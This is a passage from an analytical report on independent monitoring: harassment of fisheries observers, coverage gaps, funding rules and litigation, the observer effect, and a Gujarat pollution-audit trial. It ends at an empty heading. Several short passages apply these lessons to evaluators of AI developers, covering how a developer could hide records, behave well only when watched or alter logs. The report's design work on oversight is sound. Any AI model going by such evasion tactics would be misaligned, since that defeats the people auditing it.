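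Observers have some reason to expect that reporting harassment won't lead to action. Jeroue and colleagues cite earlier research on Alaska, which found that most harassment cases between 2010 and 2020 were dismissed or not prosecuted because information was missing or incomplete. An observer who expects this may write an incomplete report or none at all, which makes the next case harder to prosecute too.

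### How mistreatment damages the data

Harassment, interference with sampling and pressure on the observer's employer each distort the data differently, and checks that catch one may miss the others.

In a case that ended in 2024, the government charged a factory foreman on the *North Star*, a vessel that catches and processes fish off Alaska, with harassing an observer. The charge covered conduct that had sexual connotations or otherwise created an intimidating, hostile or offensive environment. The foreman settled for $16,200.

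A frightened observer may avoid part of the deck, skip a haul or leave a violation out of the record. Pressure can also begin with a small request. A prevention manager at an Alaskan organisation that supports victims of sexual violence told Congress that crews ask observers to cook or shuck scallops. Refusing sets an observer apart from the team, but agreeing means leaving their post, which the crew can then use against them. She warned that the pressure could escalate until the observer lost access to food, sleeping quarters or the captain's deck.

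Harassment can continue to damage the data after the voyage if the observer quits and a beginner takes over. Jeroue and colleagues describe the effect on data as a subject for future research, so there is no good estimate of how much information is lost to harassment.

**Interference with sampling.** The owner and operator of another Alaskan vessel, the *Pacific Star*, faced a charge of discarding catch before the observer could sample it. The government proposed a $3,000 penalty and settled for $2,700. Observers usually examine part of the catch and scale up, so removing a small amount of fish can have a large effect on the estimate. If the sample is a tenth of a haul, taking 20 kilograms of halibut out of it lowers the estimate for the whole haul by 200 kilograms. Unlike intimidation, this can happen without the observer noticing, in which case the records will look sound.

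A $2,700 penalty seems unlikely to deter a vessel that would lose much more if its fleet reached a bycatch limit and had to stop fishing.

The clearest evidence of pressure on observers' employers is still the old Alaskan system, in which captains could turn away particular observers. Respondents from around the country similarly said in the 2016 survey that a report serious enough to stop a vessel from fishing could leave the observer with fewer deployments. Nobody appears to have checked these accounts, and losing work because a vessel is stuck in port is not necessarily retaliation.

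Employer pressure, if it happens, can bias the data without any observer recording something false. Suppose half the observers record every violation they see and the rest record only 50% of those they see. If trips are divided equally, observers record 75% of the violations they see overall. If captains' complaints reduce the strict observers' share of trips to a third, the figure falls to 67%. Comparing observers' assignments before and after complaints might reveal the change, but reviewing each observer's work would not.

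Embedded evaluators at AI companies face much less physical danger than fisheries observers, but they could easily face the other two problems. A developer could remove relevant records before an evaluator sees them, or ask the evaluator's employer to send someone else next time.

### Keith Davis and Eritara Aati Kaierua

Deaths among American observers are rare. Wang and DiCosimo count six work-related deaths in the more than 40 years before 2015. Observers on foreign ships far from land can be harder to protect, and two of their cases remain unsettled.

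Keith Davis, an experienced American observer, disappeared in September 2015 from the *Victoria No. 168*, a Panamanian-flagged carrier ship in the Pacific off Peru. He had been monitoring transshipment, the transfer of catch from fishing vessels to a carrier at sea. Searchers never found his body. Panamanian and American officials investigated but did not establish how he went overboard, and no murder charge followed. Friends and colleagues suspected foul play, though an accident is also possible.

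The fisheries agency commissioned the review by Heinz and colleagues after it lost three observers in 2015 and 2016. Wang and DiCosimo wrote in 2019 that two of the losses were health-related and that the cause of the third, evidently Davis's, was still unknown. The reviewers did not attribute any of the three to systemic shortcomings in the domestic safety programmes. This offers limited reassurance about Davis's case, because he was working in an international programme over which the US government had little control.

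Eritara Aati Kaierua, an observer from Kiribati, died in March 2020 on the *Win Far No. 636*, a Taiwanese-flagged tuna vessel. Crew members found him in his cabin. The first autopsy attributed his death to a blow to the head, and police in Kiribati opened a murder investigation. A later medical opinion attributed the death to natural causes linked to high blood pressure. It is disputed whether there was a crime, and his family continued to press for answers.

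Neither death shows which funding model is safer, because the cause is unknown in one case and disputed in the other. The cases do illustrate how hard it is to investigate a death when the ship is far from port and everyone else on board works for the vessel. WCPFC (2026), the commission that manages tuna fishing in the western and central Pacific, reports that its observers still encounter obstruction, intimidation and interference.

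### Does the funding model affect harassment?

Alaska is the best place to compare the two arrangements, because large vessels there hire their own observers while the agency hires those on small boats. The 2024 figures appear to favour direct contracting. Observers on small boats in the Bering Sea and Aleutian Islands reported sexual harassment on 0.52% of their days at sea, about eight times the rate on large processing vessels, which had the next-highest rate.

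The gap is weak evidence because observers spent only about 860 days on those small boats in 2024, and 0.52% of that is four or five days. The average observed trip there lasted between five and six days, so one bad trip could account for the whole figure.

Even with more data, the comparison would run into the problem that Jeroue and colleagues tried to solve for the whole programme:

reported rate = harassment rate × share who report

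Suppose 10% of observers are harassed whether the agency or the vessel hires the provider, but 45% of those harassed report it when the agency hires the provider and only 20% do when the vessel does. The reported rates would be 4.5% and 2%, so direct contracting by the vessel would look safer because it discouraged reports.

The two fleets also differ in ways unrelated to payment. Voyages on the large processing vessels last much longer, which gives conflicts more time to develop. A large vessel has more people who might harass an observer, but also more witnesses and a company that can discipline harassers. A small boat may have little privacy, and its captain may be both the harasser and the owner. In official statements across Alaska, observers named crew or processing workers as the perpetrators in 46% of cases, captains or other officers in 37%, and other observers in 10%. The share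 of observers who are women may also differ between the fleets, and women experience much more harassment than men.

Alaska's move to a levy in 2013 might have allowed a before-and-after comparison, but the survey data start in 2016. The survey asked respondents to name their employer, but Jeroue and colleagues did not include this in their models. It would have been a poor substitute for the funding model anyway, because one provider, AIS, serves both fleets. Asking what type of vessel each incident happened on would be more useful, though with so few respondents from small boats, the researchers might need several years of answers.

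The national survey can't settle the matter either, because Wang and DiCosimo published harassment figures only for the country as a whole. They did report general job satisfaction by programme, on a scale from 1 to 5. In the north-east, observers rated the industry-funded scallop programme 4.12 and the main observer programme 3.61. The pattern was reversed on the west coast, where observers rated work in the catch-share fisheries 3.36 and work in the other fisheries 4.00. Vessels in the catch-share fisheries hold shares of a quota and generally pay for their observers. Only about 25 people rated each west coast programme, and satisfaction is at best a rough proxy for good treatment.

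Observers' reasons for not reporting harassment are better evidence, though still indirect. About nine in ten observer days in Alaska are on vessels or at plants that pay the provider directly, so the survey there mostly describes direct contracting. If observers stayed silent mainly because their employers depended on the vessels, more of them would presumably have mentioned distrust of their employer or fear for their job. Far more said they expected that nothing would be done. This suggests that much harassment would still go unreported if someone else paid, although observers who had lost their jobs were the least likely to answer the survey.

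The surveys therefore cannot show whether direct contracting leads to more harassment than agency contracts. I expect any effect to appear mainly after a complaint, when the provider must choose between its employee and its client.

 This is also where protections for the individual observer can help, whoever pays.

### Protections under any funding model

Observers in Alaska can report harassment to the fisheries agency's staff, its law enforcement office or a victim advocate, so their employer can't bury a complaint by ignoring it. NOAA Fisheries' *New Study Finds Incidents of Fishery Observer Harassment in Alaska Maritime Workplace* (2025) also lists a 24-hour law enforcement hotline. Since 2022, observers have also been able to make a restricted report to a separate workplace violence office, which does not pass it to investigators. This may help someone who wants support without an investigation,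 but the harasser faces no consequences and the next observer gets no warning.

A way to report harassment outside the employer is only useful if someone answers and follows up. Respondents to the 2016 survey rated the agency's staff 3.39 out of 5 for resolving incidents, practically the same as their own employers, at 3.35. Telling people what happened to their reports would be an easy improvement, since 58% never found out.

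One respondent in 2016 suggested letting observers choose their vessels so they could avoid certain captains and crews. The agency does not allow this because it would bias the sample. It would also let captains and crews escape monitoring by being hostile to observers.

A narrower right avoids most of this. An observer could refuse a particular vessel on safety grounds, and the vessel would have to wait in port until the agency had dealt with the problem and found a replacement. The owner would lose fishing time because of the crew's behaviour, and so would have a reason to control it. The same rule would suit embedded evaluators, since a developer that drove one out should not be able to continue unmonitored until the next one arrived.

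**Guaranteed pay after a complaint.** More than half of the respondents in 2016 had no contract, or had one that covered a single trip or less than three months. A provider can stop offering them work without having to dismiss them. An observer who leaves a ten-week voyage after two weeks may also lose eight weeks of pay.

A guarantee would be affordable, by a rough calculation. If 50 observers a year each received 30 days of pay at $405, the full daily rate that providers charge large vessels in Alaska, the cost would be about $608,000. That is under 6% of what those vessels and plants paid for observers in 2024. Covering only wages would cost less, but more people would probably report harassment if doing so no longer cost them money. The agency would also need some protection against invented complaints, such as a limit on the number of paid days. Under direct contracting, it could make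 the guarantee a condition of each provider's permit, or it could write the guarantee into its own contracts.

Harassing an observer is illegal whoever employs them, and NOAA Fisheries says it will seek criminal prosecution in the most serious cases. Most complaints lead to much milder outcomes. Observers in Alaska filed 114 statements about safety and their work environment in 2024. When the agency compiled its figures, 47 were still under investigation, three had contributed to written warnings, and nine were part of cases sent to prosecutors.

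Penalties can also be reduced in settlement. An assistant cook on the *Arica* faced a $19,000 penalty for harassing two female observers and settled for $4,000. The government charged individual workers in all three harassment cases that the agency concluded in 2024, including this one, but charged the vessels' owners in the cases about interference with sampling. Making owners liable for harassment too, at least where they ignored earlier warnings, would put the cost on the people who choose the crew.

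## Coverage shortfalls in New England and the western Pacific

Protecting observers improves the data only from trips that carry one, and in many fisheries most trips don't. *Federal Fisheries Management* (2024), a review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that observer coverage in American fisheries ranged from zero to 100% of trips. Fisheries officials attributed much of the variation to funding. In fiscal year 2021, the federal government paid $53 million of the $75 million spent on observers, and industry paid the rest. Officials said each region's share of the federal money followed historical patterns and had changed little.

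The auditors looked closely at five fisheries:

| Fishery | Share of trips observed | Who pays | Vessels or permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bering Sea pollock (trawl) | 100% (2023) | Industry | 96 |
| West Coast groundfish (longlines and traps) | 41% (2022) | Government | 223 |
| Hawaii tuna (deep-set longline) | 17.4% (2023) | Government | 164 |
| New England scallops (dredge) | 10.8% (2023) | Both | 595 |
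| Gulf of Mexico shrimp (trawl) | About 2% (2021) | Government | 1,311 |

The table is weaker evidence for industry payment than it seems. Pollock is the only fishery that pays for all its observers, and it has complete coverage, but its vessels are few, use a small number of ports and earn enough to afford an observer. Many Gulf shrimpers could not pay the $600 a day that an observer costs there, according to the agency's regional officials, and they work from ports scattered along the coast. Scallop vessels also pay for observers, but their coverage is lower than in two of the fisheries that rely on federal money.

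Congress sometimes provides extra money when bycatch of a particular animal becomes a concern. It did so for observers on Hawaii's tuna longliners, which were catching false killer whales, a protected species, but coverage there still fell short of the 20% target in 2023. Staff turnover also makes observers more expensive. One provider told the auditors that almost half its recruits left after a year, so it generally hired two to three times as many people as it needed at any given time.

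GAO recommended that the fisheries agency work out what each region needs for observers and report the results to Congress. The agency agreed, but GAO still listed the recommendation as open in March 2026.

### The Atlantic herring rule

In 2014, the agency rejected plans to put observers on every herring and mackerel trip off the Atlantic coast. Vessels would have contributed at most $325 a day and the government would have paid the rest, but the agency could not promise money that Congress had not yet appropriated. The *Draft IFM Omnibus Amendment* (2015), a later plan for industry-funded monitoring in the region, avoided this problem by replacing the compulsory coverage level with a target, which the agency could approve without guaranteeing the money to reach it.

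The final rule, published in February 2020, set the target for herring at 50% of trips. Judge William Smith, in *Relentless Inc. v. U.S. Department of Commerce* (2025), described how it divides the bill. The agency pays to train and certify at-sea monitors, who do a similar job to observers, and to process their data. Vessels pay the monitors' daily wages and travel. Government-funded observers already sail on some herring trips under a separate programme, so the vessels only have to make up the difference:

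industry-funded coverage = 50% − government-funded coverage

If the government covers 10% of trips, vessels pay for another 40%. If a budget cut then reduces the government's share to 5%, the vessels' share rises to 45%, and their bill goes up by an eighth even though they are fishing as before.

The agency estimated that a monitor would cost a vessel $710 a day. The federal appeals court in Washington noted in a 2022 opinion, republished by Tax Notes, that this could cut annual returns by about 20%. Large Alaskan vessels paid $405 a day in 2024, and many earn far more than a herring boat.

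The agency also waives the requirement if no monitor is available, if a vessel is helping another to tow a net and will carry no fish, or if the vessel intends to land less than 50 tonnes of herring. The last exemption could matter a lot when catch limits are low. The Atlantic States Marine Fisheries Commission's *Atlantic Herring Area 1A 2026 Effort Controls* (2026) allow the main class of herring vessel to land 240,000 pounds a week, or about 109 tonnes, in the inshore Gulf of Maine. If the monitoring programme were running, a vessel could land that amount in three trips of about 36 tonnes without needing a monitor.

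The programme began in July 2021, more than a year late. NOAA Fisheries' *Status of Industry Cost Reimbursement for Atlantic Herring Industry-Funded Monitoring* (2023) explains that the agency reimbursed vessels for all their at-sea monitoring costs with temporary funding, and paid directly for the cameras that some vessels used instead. The agency suspended the programme on 1 April 2023 because it could no longer afford its own administrative costs.

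An industry-funded programme therefore ran for 21 months on federal money and stopped when that money ran out. The vessels' legal duty to pay was not enough to sustain it, because the agency still had to train the monitors and process their records. Any scheme that charges firms for monitoring but relies on an annual budget for its administration has the same weakness.

The New England Fishery Management Council, which designed the programme, has been reluctant to abolish it. According to its *April Meeting Summary* (2026), members reviewed public comments that included a request to rescind industry-funded monitoring and left their work plan unchanged. On 1 May, Eugenio Piñeiro Soler, the head of NOAA Fisheries, asked them to reconsider. He wrote that monitoring had never reached 50% of trips and had been too limited to show whether the programme met its goals. He added that the Secretary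 of Commerce could prepare the change if the council did not act. The council put his request on its *Agenda* (2026) for June.

Soler's argument about the lack of results is somewhat circular. There was too little monitoring to evaluate, partly because the agency had not funded its own share. He had a better argument in the state of the herring stock. Vessels that can catch very little fish still pay the full daily rate for a monitor, so the charge takes a larger part of their income when they can least afford it.

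### What *Loper Bright* left undecided

Two groups of herring fishermen sued over the rule in 2020. They accepted that the agency could make them carry a monitor but denied that it could make them pay for one. The lower courts sided with the agency, relying on the *Chevron* doctrine, under which judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute.

The Supreme Court's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) overruled *Chevron*, so judges now have to decide for themselves whether an agency has acted within its powers. The fishermen had also asked the justices to rule on the charge itself, but the Court's 2023 order accepting the case limited it to the question about *Chevron*. The justices sent both lawsuits back to the lower courts without deciding whether herring vessels had to pay.

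In July 2025, Smith upheld the rule again, this time without deferring to the agency. The Magnuson-Stevens Act, the main US fisheries law, allows fishery plans to require observers, and he started from the usual principle that the government does not reimburse businesses for the cost of compliance. He also relied on a clause that permits other "necessary and appropriate" conservation measures. Another clause penalises owners who fail to pay for observer services, which would make little sense if Congress had never expected owners to pay.

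The fishermen's best argument is that Congress expressly made vessels pay for observers in three situations elsewhere in the Act, including on foreign ships and in fisheries off Alaska, so it may have left out herring vessels deliberately. Smith replied that Congress had not limited the penalty for non-payment to foreign ships, and that the "necessary and appropriate" clause gave the agency broad discretion. The fishermen's lawyers announced an appeal in New Civil Liberties Alliance's *Relentless v. Dept. of Commerce Notice of Appeal* (2025), arguing that silence in a statute gives an agency no power.

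The other lawsuit went back to the appeals court in Washington, which heard new arguments in late 2024, according to a Reuters report carried by Saving Seafood. By January 2026 the court had put the case on hold, as the Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *AFP Foundation Files Amicus Brief in Relentless v. Department of Commerce* (2026) noted. Both appeals were still pending in May, when Soler told the council that removing the rule would help end them. If the agency withdraws the rule, the courts may never decide whether the charge was legal.

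A ruling against the agency would threaten charges based only on the Act's general clauses, but it would probably not affect the Alaskan levy, which Congress specifically authorised in the Act. Legislators who want firms to pay for their own monitoring can avoid most of this uncertainty by writing the charge into the law.

### Groundfish and scallops

Monitoring of New England's groundfish vessels, which catch cod, haddock and flounder, depends more openly on Congress. An earlier cost-sharing proposal for them was among those the agency could not approve, according to the *Draft IFM Omnibus Amendment*. Under rules that took effect in early 2023, the target for most of the fleet is to monitor every trip for four years if federal money covers both the agency's costs and the vessels'. If there is less money, the target drops to the share of trips it can cover, but no lower than 40%. If federal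 money cannot cover even 40%, vessels have to pay.

A vote in Congress could thus cut the target by more than half without any change in the fishery. Vessel owners have little reason to complain while the government pays, but they cannot know a few years ahead whether they will have to pay themselves. The agency can at least fall back on the floor, whereas in the herring fishery the extra monitoring stopped altogether.

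In the scallop fishery, a vessel that carries an observer is allowed extra catch to offset the cost. This catch comes out of an amount reserved from the overall limit, so vessels without an observer give up a little of what they might have caught. In effect, the whole fleet shares the cost, so Congress does not have to appropriate money each year and the owner of a selected vessel does not have to bear all of it.

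The value of this compensation depends on the price of scallops. Suppose, for illustration, that an observer costs $700 a day and the vessel may catch an extra 60 pounds for each observed day. At $12 a pound, the extra catch brings in $720, and the owner roughly breaks even before fuel and labour. At $9, it brings in $540, and the owner loses $160 a day. At $15, the owner gains $200 a day and may want to take an observer as often as possible or stay at sea longer with one on board, which could make observed trips unrepresentative.

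Letting vessels catch extra scallops makes observers affordable, but someone still has to decide how many trips to observe. Coverage was 10.8% in 2023, so scientists had to extrapolate from a small sample, and GAO found that estimates of the fishery's bycatch could be very uncertain.

### Tuna vessels in the western Pacific

The commission that manages tuna fishing in the western and central Pacific has different observer rules for its two main types of vessel. Purse seiners, which surround schools of tuna with a large net, have had to carry an observer on every trip since 2010. Longliners, which set lines carrying thousands of baited hooks, have needed only 5% observer coverage since 2012, according to Sharks Pacific's *The Invisible Catch* (2026). The advocacy group counts about 2,000 longliners, which set more than 600 million hooks a year. If observers watch 5% of those hooks, about 570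 million go unwatched.

These figures are requirements, and actual coverage can differ. The commission suspended the purse-seine requirement during the pandemic, from April 2020 until the end of 2022. Individual longline fleets can exceed or miss the 5% minimum, and their coverage rate also depends on whether it is measured in trips or hooks. A fleet that sends observers mainly on short trips might cover 5% of its trips but a much smaller share of its hooks.

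Higher coverage would leave some problems with independence unsolved. Sharks Pacific reports that observers often come from the same country as the fleet they monitor, that vessel operators sometimes pay them, and that some have worked as crew on the same boat. Placing more observers on longliners would also mean more people working far from help, a serious consideration given the unresolved deaths in the Pacific.

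The group wants the commission to require observers on every longline trip. It values the longliners' annual catch at $1.6 billion. If each of the 2,000 vessels spent 200 days a year at sea, full coverage would require 400,000 observer days. At the $405 a day that large Alaskan vessels pay, this would cost $162 million, or about 10% of the value of the catch. Coverage of 20% would cost about $32 million, or 2%. These estimates are rough, because the number of days is a guess and wages and travel costs in the Pacific are different. A levy of the size used in Alaska might pay for several times the present minimum coverage, but it could not pay for an observer on every vessel.

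Cameras could fill part of the gap. Software can now search the recordings and flag events for a person to check, which saves many hours of viewing. But a camera on deck can't record a shark that the crew cuts loose underwater, and there is little footage of many shark species to train the software on.

### What low coverage misses

Suppose a crew breaks a rule on n trips during a year, and each trip independently has a probability c of carrying an observer. The chance that any one of these trips has no observer is 1 − c. The chance that none of them has one is (1 − c) multiplied by itself n times. The chance that an observer is present for at least one violation is therefore

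1 − (1 − c)^n

At 5% coverage and with ten violating trips, this is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. The crew has a 60% chance of getting through the year without an observer seeing anything. The same calculation for some of the coverage rates above gives:

| Coverage | 3 violating trips | 10 violating trips | 50 violating trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (Gulf shrimp) | 6% | 18% | 64% |
| 5% (Pacific longline minimum) | 14% | 40% | 92% |
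| 10.8% (scallops) | 29% | 68% | Over 99% |
| 17.4% (Hawaii tuna) | 44% | 85% | Over 99% |
| 50% (herring target) | 88% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

Low coverage works reasonably well for catching habitual offenders, but it is most likely to miss rare but serious violations. At 5% coverage, a crew would need to break the rule on 59 trips for an observer to have at least a 95% chance of being present on one of them. At 50%, five trips would be enough.

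The result also depends on how the agency spreads its observers. If it selects 5% of vessels and observes all their trips, a vessel that commits ten violations has a 5% chance of being observed. Selecting 5% of trips from the whole fleet uses about the same number of observer days and raises the chance of observing at least one of those violations to 40%. Keeping an observer on one vessel saves travel and may help the observer get to know the crew, but it leaves most crews unobserved.

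Seeing one violation is much easier than estimating how many there were. Suppose a fleet accidentally catches 20 turtles in a year, each on a different trip, and observers cover 5% of trips. On average they will see one turtle, which scales up to the correct total of 20. But there is a 36% chance that they see none, which gives an estimate of zero, and a 26% chance that they see two or more, which gives an estimate of at least 40. The method is unbiased, but a manager who must decide this year whether to close the fishery has only one estimate to use.

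Short visits to AI developers have a similar problem. METR's three weeks at Anthropic in March 2026 amounted to about 6% of a year. An evaluator on site for a randomly chosen 6% of the time would have about a 6% chance of being there for any given brief incident. The comparison with fishing is too pessimistic where the company keeps complete logs, because an evaluator can examine those later, while a fishery observer cannot go back and count fish that a crew threw overboard last month.

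### When crews know that someone is watching

The detection formula assumes that crews behave the same way whether or not an observer is on board. But a captain almost always knows when an observer is there, and may follow the rules until the observer leaves. This observer effect can make the 40% figure far too high.

Let d be the probability that a crew planning a violation goes ahead with it in front of an observer. The chance of detecting at least one violation becomes

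1 − (1 − cd)^n

where n is now the number of trips on which the crew would break the rule if nobody were watching. With 5% coverage, ten such trips and d = 0.2, the chance is about 10%. If the crew never breaks the rule in front of an observer, d is zero and so is the chance of detection, even if the agency raises coverage to 90%.

The effect on estimates can be just as large. A hypothetical fleet makes 1,000 trips and discards 10 tonnes of fish on each unobserved trip but only 6 tonnes on each observed one. At 5% coverage, the true total is 9,800 tonnes, but the observers' average implies 6,000, or 39% too low. Raising coverage to 20% quadruples the cost of observers and still leaves the estimate 35% too low. Observing more trips reduces random error but does little to correct the bias caused by the difference between observed and unobserved trips.

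At 100% coverage, the estimate is correct because the crews discard 6 tonnes on every trip. The observers have also prevented 4,000 tonnes of discards. Crews discard less when they are observed, which distorts the data at low coverage but is a benefit at full coverage, when no trips are unobserved. This is a strong argument for concentrating observers where complete coverage is affordable, although it leaves other vessels with even less monitoring.

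There is much less evidence on the size of d than on coverage. Officials in one region and two outside stakeholders told GAO that crews could behave differently with an observer on board, especially where coverage was low. Officials in the south-east described this as a continuing concern in the Gulf shrimp fishery. GAO did not measure the effect, and interviews can't show whether it changes bycatch estimates by 2% or 40%.

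In the largest group of small boats off Alaska, observed trips were about 10% shorter than unobserved ones, though not necessarily because of the observers. If bycatch rose in proportion to trip length, and the agency multiplied the average bycatch per observed trip by the total number of trips, its estimate would be nearly 10% too low. Scaling up by the weight of fish landed would remove much of this error, because shorter trips usually land less fish. It would not correct for a captain who avoided certain fishing grounds or handled the catch more carefully in front of an observer.

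Researchers could get closer to an answer by comparing a vessel's observed and unobserved trips in the same season. Landing records and satellite tracking can show whether the vessel fished in different places, stayed out for less time or brought back different fish. They can't show what it discarded on the unobserved trips, which is usually what managers most want to know, so the amount of unrecorded bycatch would remain unknown.

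Cameras offer a better comparison if they run on every trip. The agency can then review the recordings from a random 5% of trips after the vessels return. Crews don't know which trips the agency will review, so they can't save their violations for the others. If crews behaved the same way on reviewed and unreviewed trips, and the cameras captured every violation, the chance of detecting at least one of ten violations would return to 40%. Crews might also commit fewer violations.

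Embedded evaluators could use the same method. If an AI developer had to keep complete records of how its staff and AI agents worked, evaluators could choose afterwards which weeks to examine. The developer would then gain little from behaving well only during evaluators' visits, unless it could alter the records before the evaluators arrived.

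## A randomised trial of pooled payment: factory audits in Gujarat

Comparing fishing fleets is difficult because vessels with different funding models also differ in size, trip length and earnings. In the Indian state of Gujarat, researchers avoided this problem by assigning payment arrangements to factories at random. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports the results of this two-year experiment, which the researchers ran with the state's environmental regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

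### Readings just under the limit

In 1995, farmers took the state to court for letting factories dump effluent into an irrigation canal. The Gujarat High Court responded by requiring yearly audits of heavily polluting plants, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief from 3ie, which helped fund the experiment. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured air and wastewater pollution, and sent a report to the plant and the board.

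As safeguards, the scheme barred an audit firm from serving the same plant for more than three years in a row and let the board withdraw a firm's certificate for false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, although a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000. Some auditors were evidently not taking all the samples. The board trusted the reports so little that it reviewed most of them only as a formality.

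The most striking figures are for dust from boiler chimneys, which had a legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors hired by the plants reported 73% of readings between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, and only 7% above it. When independent teams measured dust at the same plants, 19% of their readings fell in that band and 59% were over the limit.

The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, but the independent readings were widely spread, and more of them were very low. If the cluster had arisen because plants cleaned up only as much as the law required, or because the government chose a limit that most plants could just meet, the independent readings would have clustered there too. Even some clean plants seem to have received a made-up figure just under the limit, probably because it was cheaper than a measurement.

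### Four changes to the audits

The experiment covered all 473 plants, mostly textile factories, that the researchers judged subject to these audits in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions. The researchers randomly assigned 233 plants to a new system for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old one.

Under the new system, the researchers randomly assigned each plant an auditor, whom the plant had to accept. The auditor received a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. The fixed fee also protected the plants, because an auditor they couldn't replace could otherwise have demanded more money for a good report.

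Staff from independent engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings. In the second year, the researchers also tied the auditors' pay to accuracy. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

### How repeat measurements exposed false readings

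The college teams measured the same pollutants at the same points and with the same procedures as the auditors, typically ten days later. If an auditor reports 140 milligrams of dust and the second team finds 260, that one mismatch proves little, because the factory may have emitted more dust on the second day. But honest auditors' readings should fall above the repeat measurements as well as below them. If both are equally likely, at least 15 of 20 readings will be below only about 2% of the time.

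Checking a fifth of the readings is enough to deter an auditor who cheats often. If an auditor invents the results of ten visits, there is an 89% chance (1 − 0.8^10) that a team will repeat at least one of them. The checks are also cheap. Duflo and colleagues put the cost of travel, sampling and laboratory work at about 26,000 rupees per audit, so checking a fifth of the readings would add about 5,200 rupees per audit, or 12% of the auditor's fee.

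The comparison's one weakness is that plants knew when the auditor was coming but not when the second team was. They could have run their filters or turned down their boilers for the audit, which would make an honest auditor look dishonest. This may explain part of the gap, but it is unlikely to explain why nearly three-quarters of dust readings fell in such a narrow band.

### Results for reports and for pollution

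Near the end of the second year, the teams also repeated readings at plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured actual pollution at plants in both groups. The ranges below are 95% confidence intervals (each estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors).

| Outcome | Effect of the new system | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
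| False reports of compliance | Down 23 percentage points, from 29% | 16 to 31 points |
| Pollution reported by auditors, relative to the repeat reading | Up 0.21 standard deviations | 0.07 to 0.35 |
| Actual pollution, all pollutants | Down 0.21 standard deviations | 0.02 to 0.41 |
| Actual water pollution | Down 0.30 standard deviations | From a fall of 0.61 to a rise of 0.01 |
| Actual air pollution | Down 0.05 standard deviations | From a fall of 0.16 to a rise of 0.06 |
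| Readings that were truly within the limit | Up 2.7 percentage points | From a fall of 3 to a rise of 8 points |

The new system cut false reports by about 80%. Roughly three in ten plants filed no audit in a given year, which could have distorted the comparison, but the rate of false reports still fell by 19 percentage points after adjusting for the kinds of plants that filed.

Better auditors joining the new system can't explain the result either. In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once. Within the same firm, readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants under the new system than at plants under the old one. This comparison is less conclusive when it also uses the repeat measurements, because there were far fewer of them.

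Some false reporting continued at plants under the new system. Auditors there reported 39% of dust readings in the band just under the limit, but only 14% of the repeat readings fell in that band.

The evidence on actual pollution is weaker. Pollution fell by an estimated 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much readings vary between plants). For one common measure of organic pollution in wastewater, that would be about 43 milligrams per litre, which is large next to the legal limit of 30. But a few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the estimate, and limiting their influence reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that several of the researchers belong to, puts the reduction at 28% for air and water pollutants. The trial found no clear effect on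 air pollution alone.

Almost all of the reduction came from the worst polluters, so the share of readings within the limit barely changed. Honest audits probably affected these plants most because the board was more likely to punish them. When its own inspectors found a plant less than 50% over the limit, the board threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities in under 10% of cases. It did so in over 70% of cases when a plant was at more than ten times the limit.

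### Why the trial does not isolate payment

Under the new system, plants no longer chose their auditor or paid the fee. The fee also nearly doubled, and auditors faced repeat measurements to check their readings. In the earlier model of leniency, these changes lower p and raise q, so either the lower p or the higher q could have produced the result.

Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each part of the reform separately, but they argue that each part depends on the others. Auditors could accept a higher fee without doing more work, and repeat measurements would have less effect if plants could still reward auditors for a reputation for leniency. This is plausible, but the trial didn't test it. Pooled payment might achieve little without repeat measurements, or repeat measurements might produce most of the effect even if plants still paid their auditors directly.

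The accuracy bonus came closest to being tested separately, because the other changes had already been in place for a year. Reported pollution at plants under the new system had been falling relative to other plants, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began (95% range 0.08 to 0.44). This suggests that paying for accuracy helped. However, every auditor in the new system became eligible at once, so there was no random comparison group. The researchers had also just shown auditors how the formula scored their first-year readings, and several new audit firms joined that year. Either might have contributed to the jump.

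Duflo and colleagues also report what they call tentative evidence that repeat measurements work by themselves. Among plants that still hired their own auditors, reports became more accurate when another of the auditor's readings had recently been checked.

The researchers raised the money in the central pool, so the trial did not test whether firms would keep paying into a fund for audits that could expose them. The trial was also short, and according to the paper, the teams repeating the measurements might start to collude with the auditors over a longer period.

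### What Gujarat adopted

The board's leadership approved the reforms in 2012, but the High Court, which had created the audits, had to agree to any change and did not do so until 2015. Since then, according to J-PAL, software has assigned auditors at random, and neither the auditors nor the board's officials can influence the match. Plants pay a fixed fee. The board was still assigning auditors at random in 2020, according to a notice republished in Simpliance's *Gujarat Pollution Control Board (GPCB) Issues Office Orders* (2020).

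Gujarat did not carry the trial's repeat measurements over into policy. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* announced that someone would double-check auditors' work, but 3ie found in 2019 that officials were only reading the reports, where an invented figure just under the limit looks normal. 3ie suggests that a shortage of staff or money, or the influence of existing auditors, may have prevented the repeat measurements. The trial's 80% reduction is therefore a poor forecast for Gujarat's current scheme, which seems not to have had a comparable trial.

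Other states changed their audit systems less. In 2017, Odisha's pollution control board issued an order under which medium-risk plants would pay it a fixed fee, set at 25,000 rupees a year for the larger plants. The board would choose the plants' auditors at random and pay them (OSPCB 2017). Two years later, 3ie reported that the state had not changed its system in practice.

In August 2025, India adopted national audit rules. The notification from the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) requires auditors to be assigned at random but leaves fees and payment methods to later guidelines. An auditor's listed duties also include audits "upon assignment by the project proponent", meaning the audited firm. Depending on how the ministry interprets this clause, firms could still choose their own auditors.

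### Which AI checks someone could repeat

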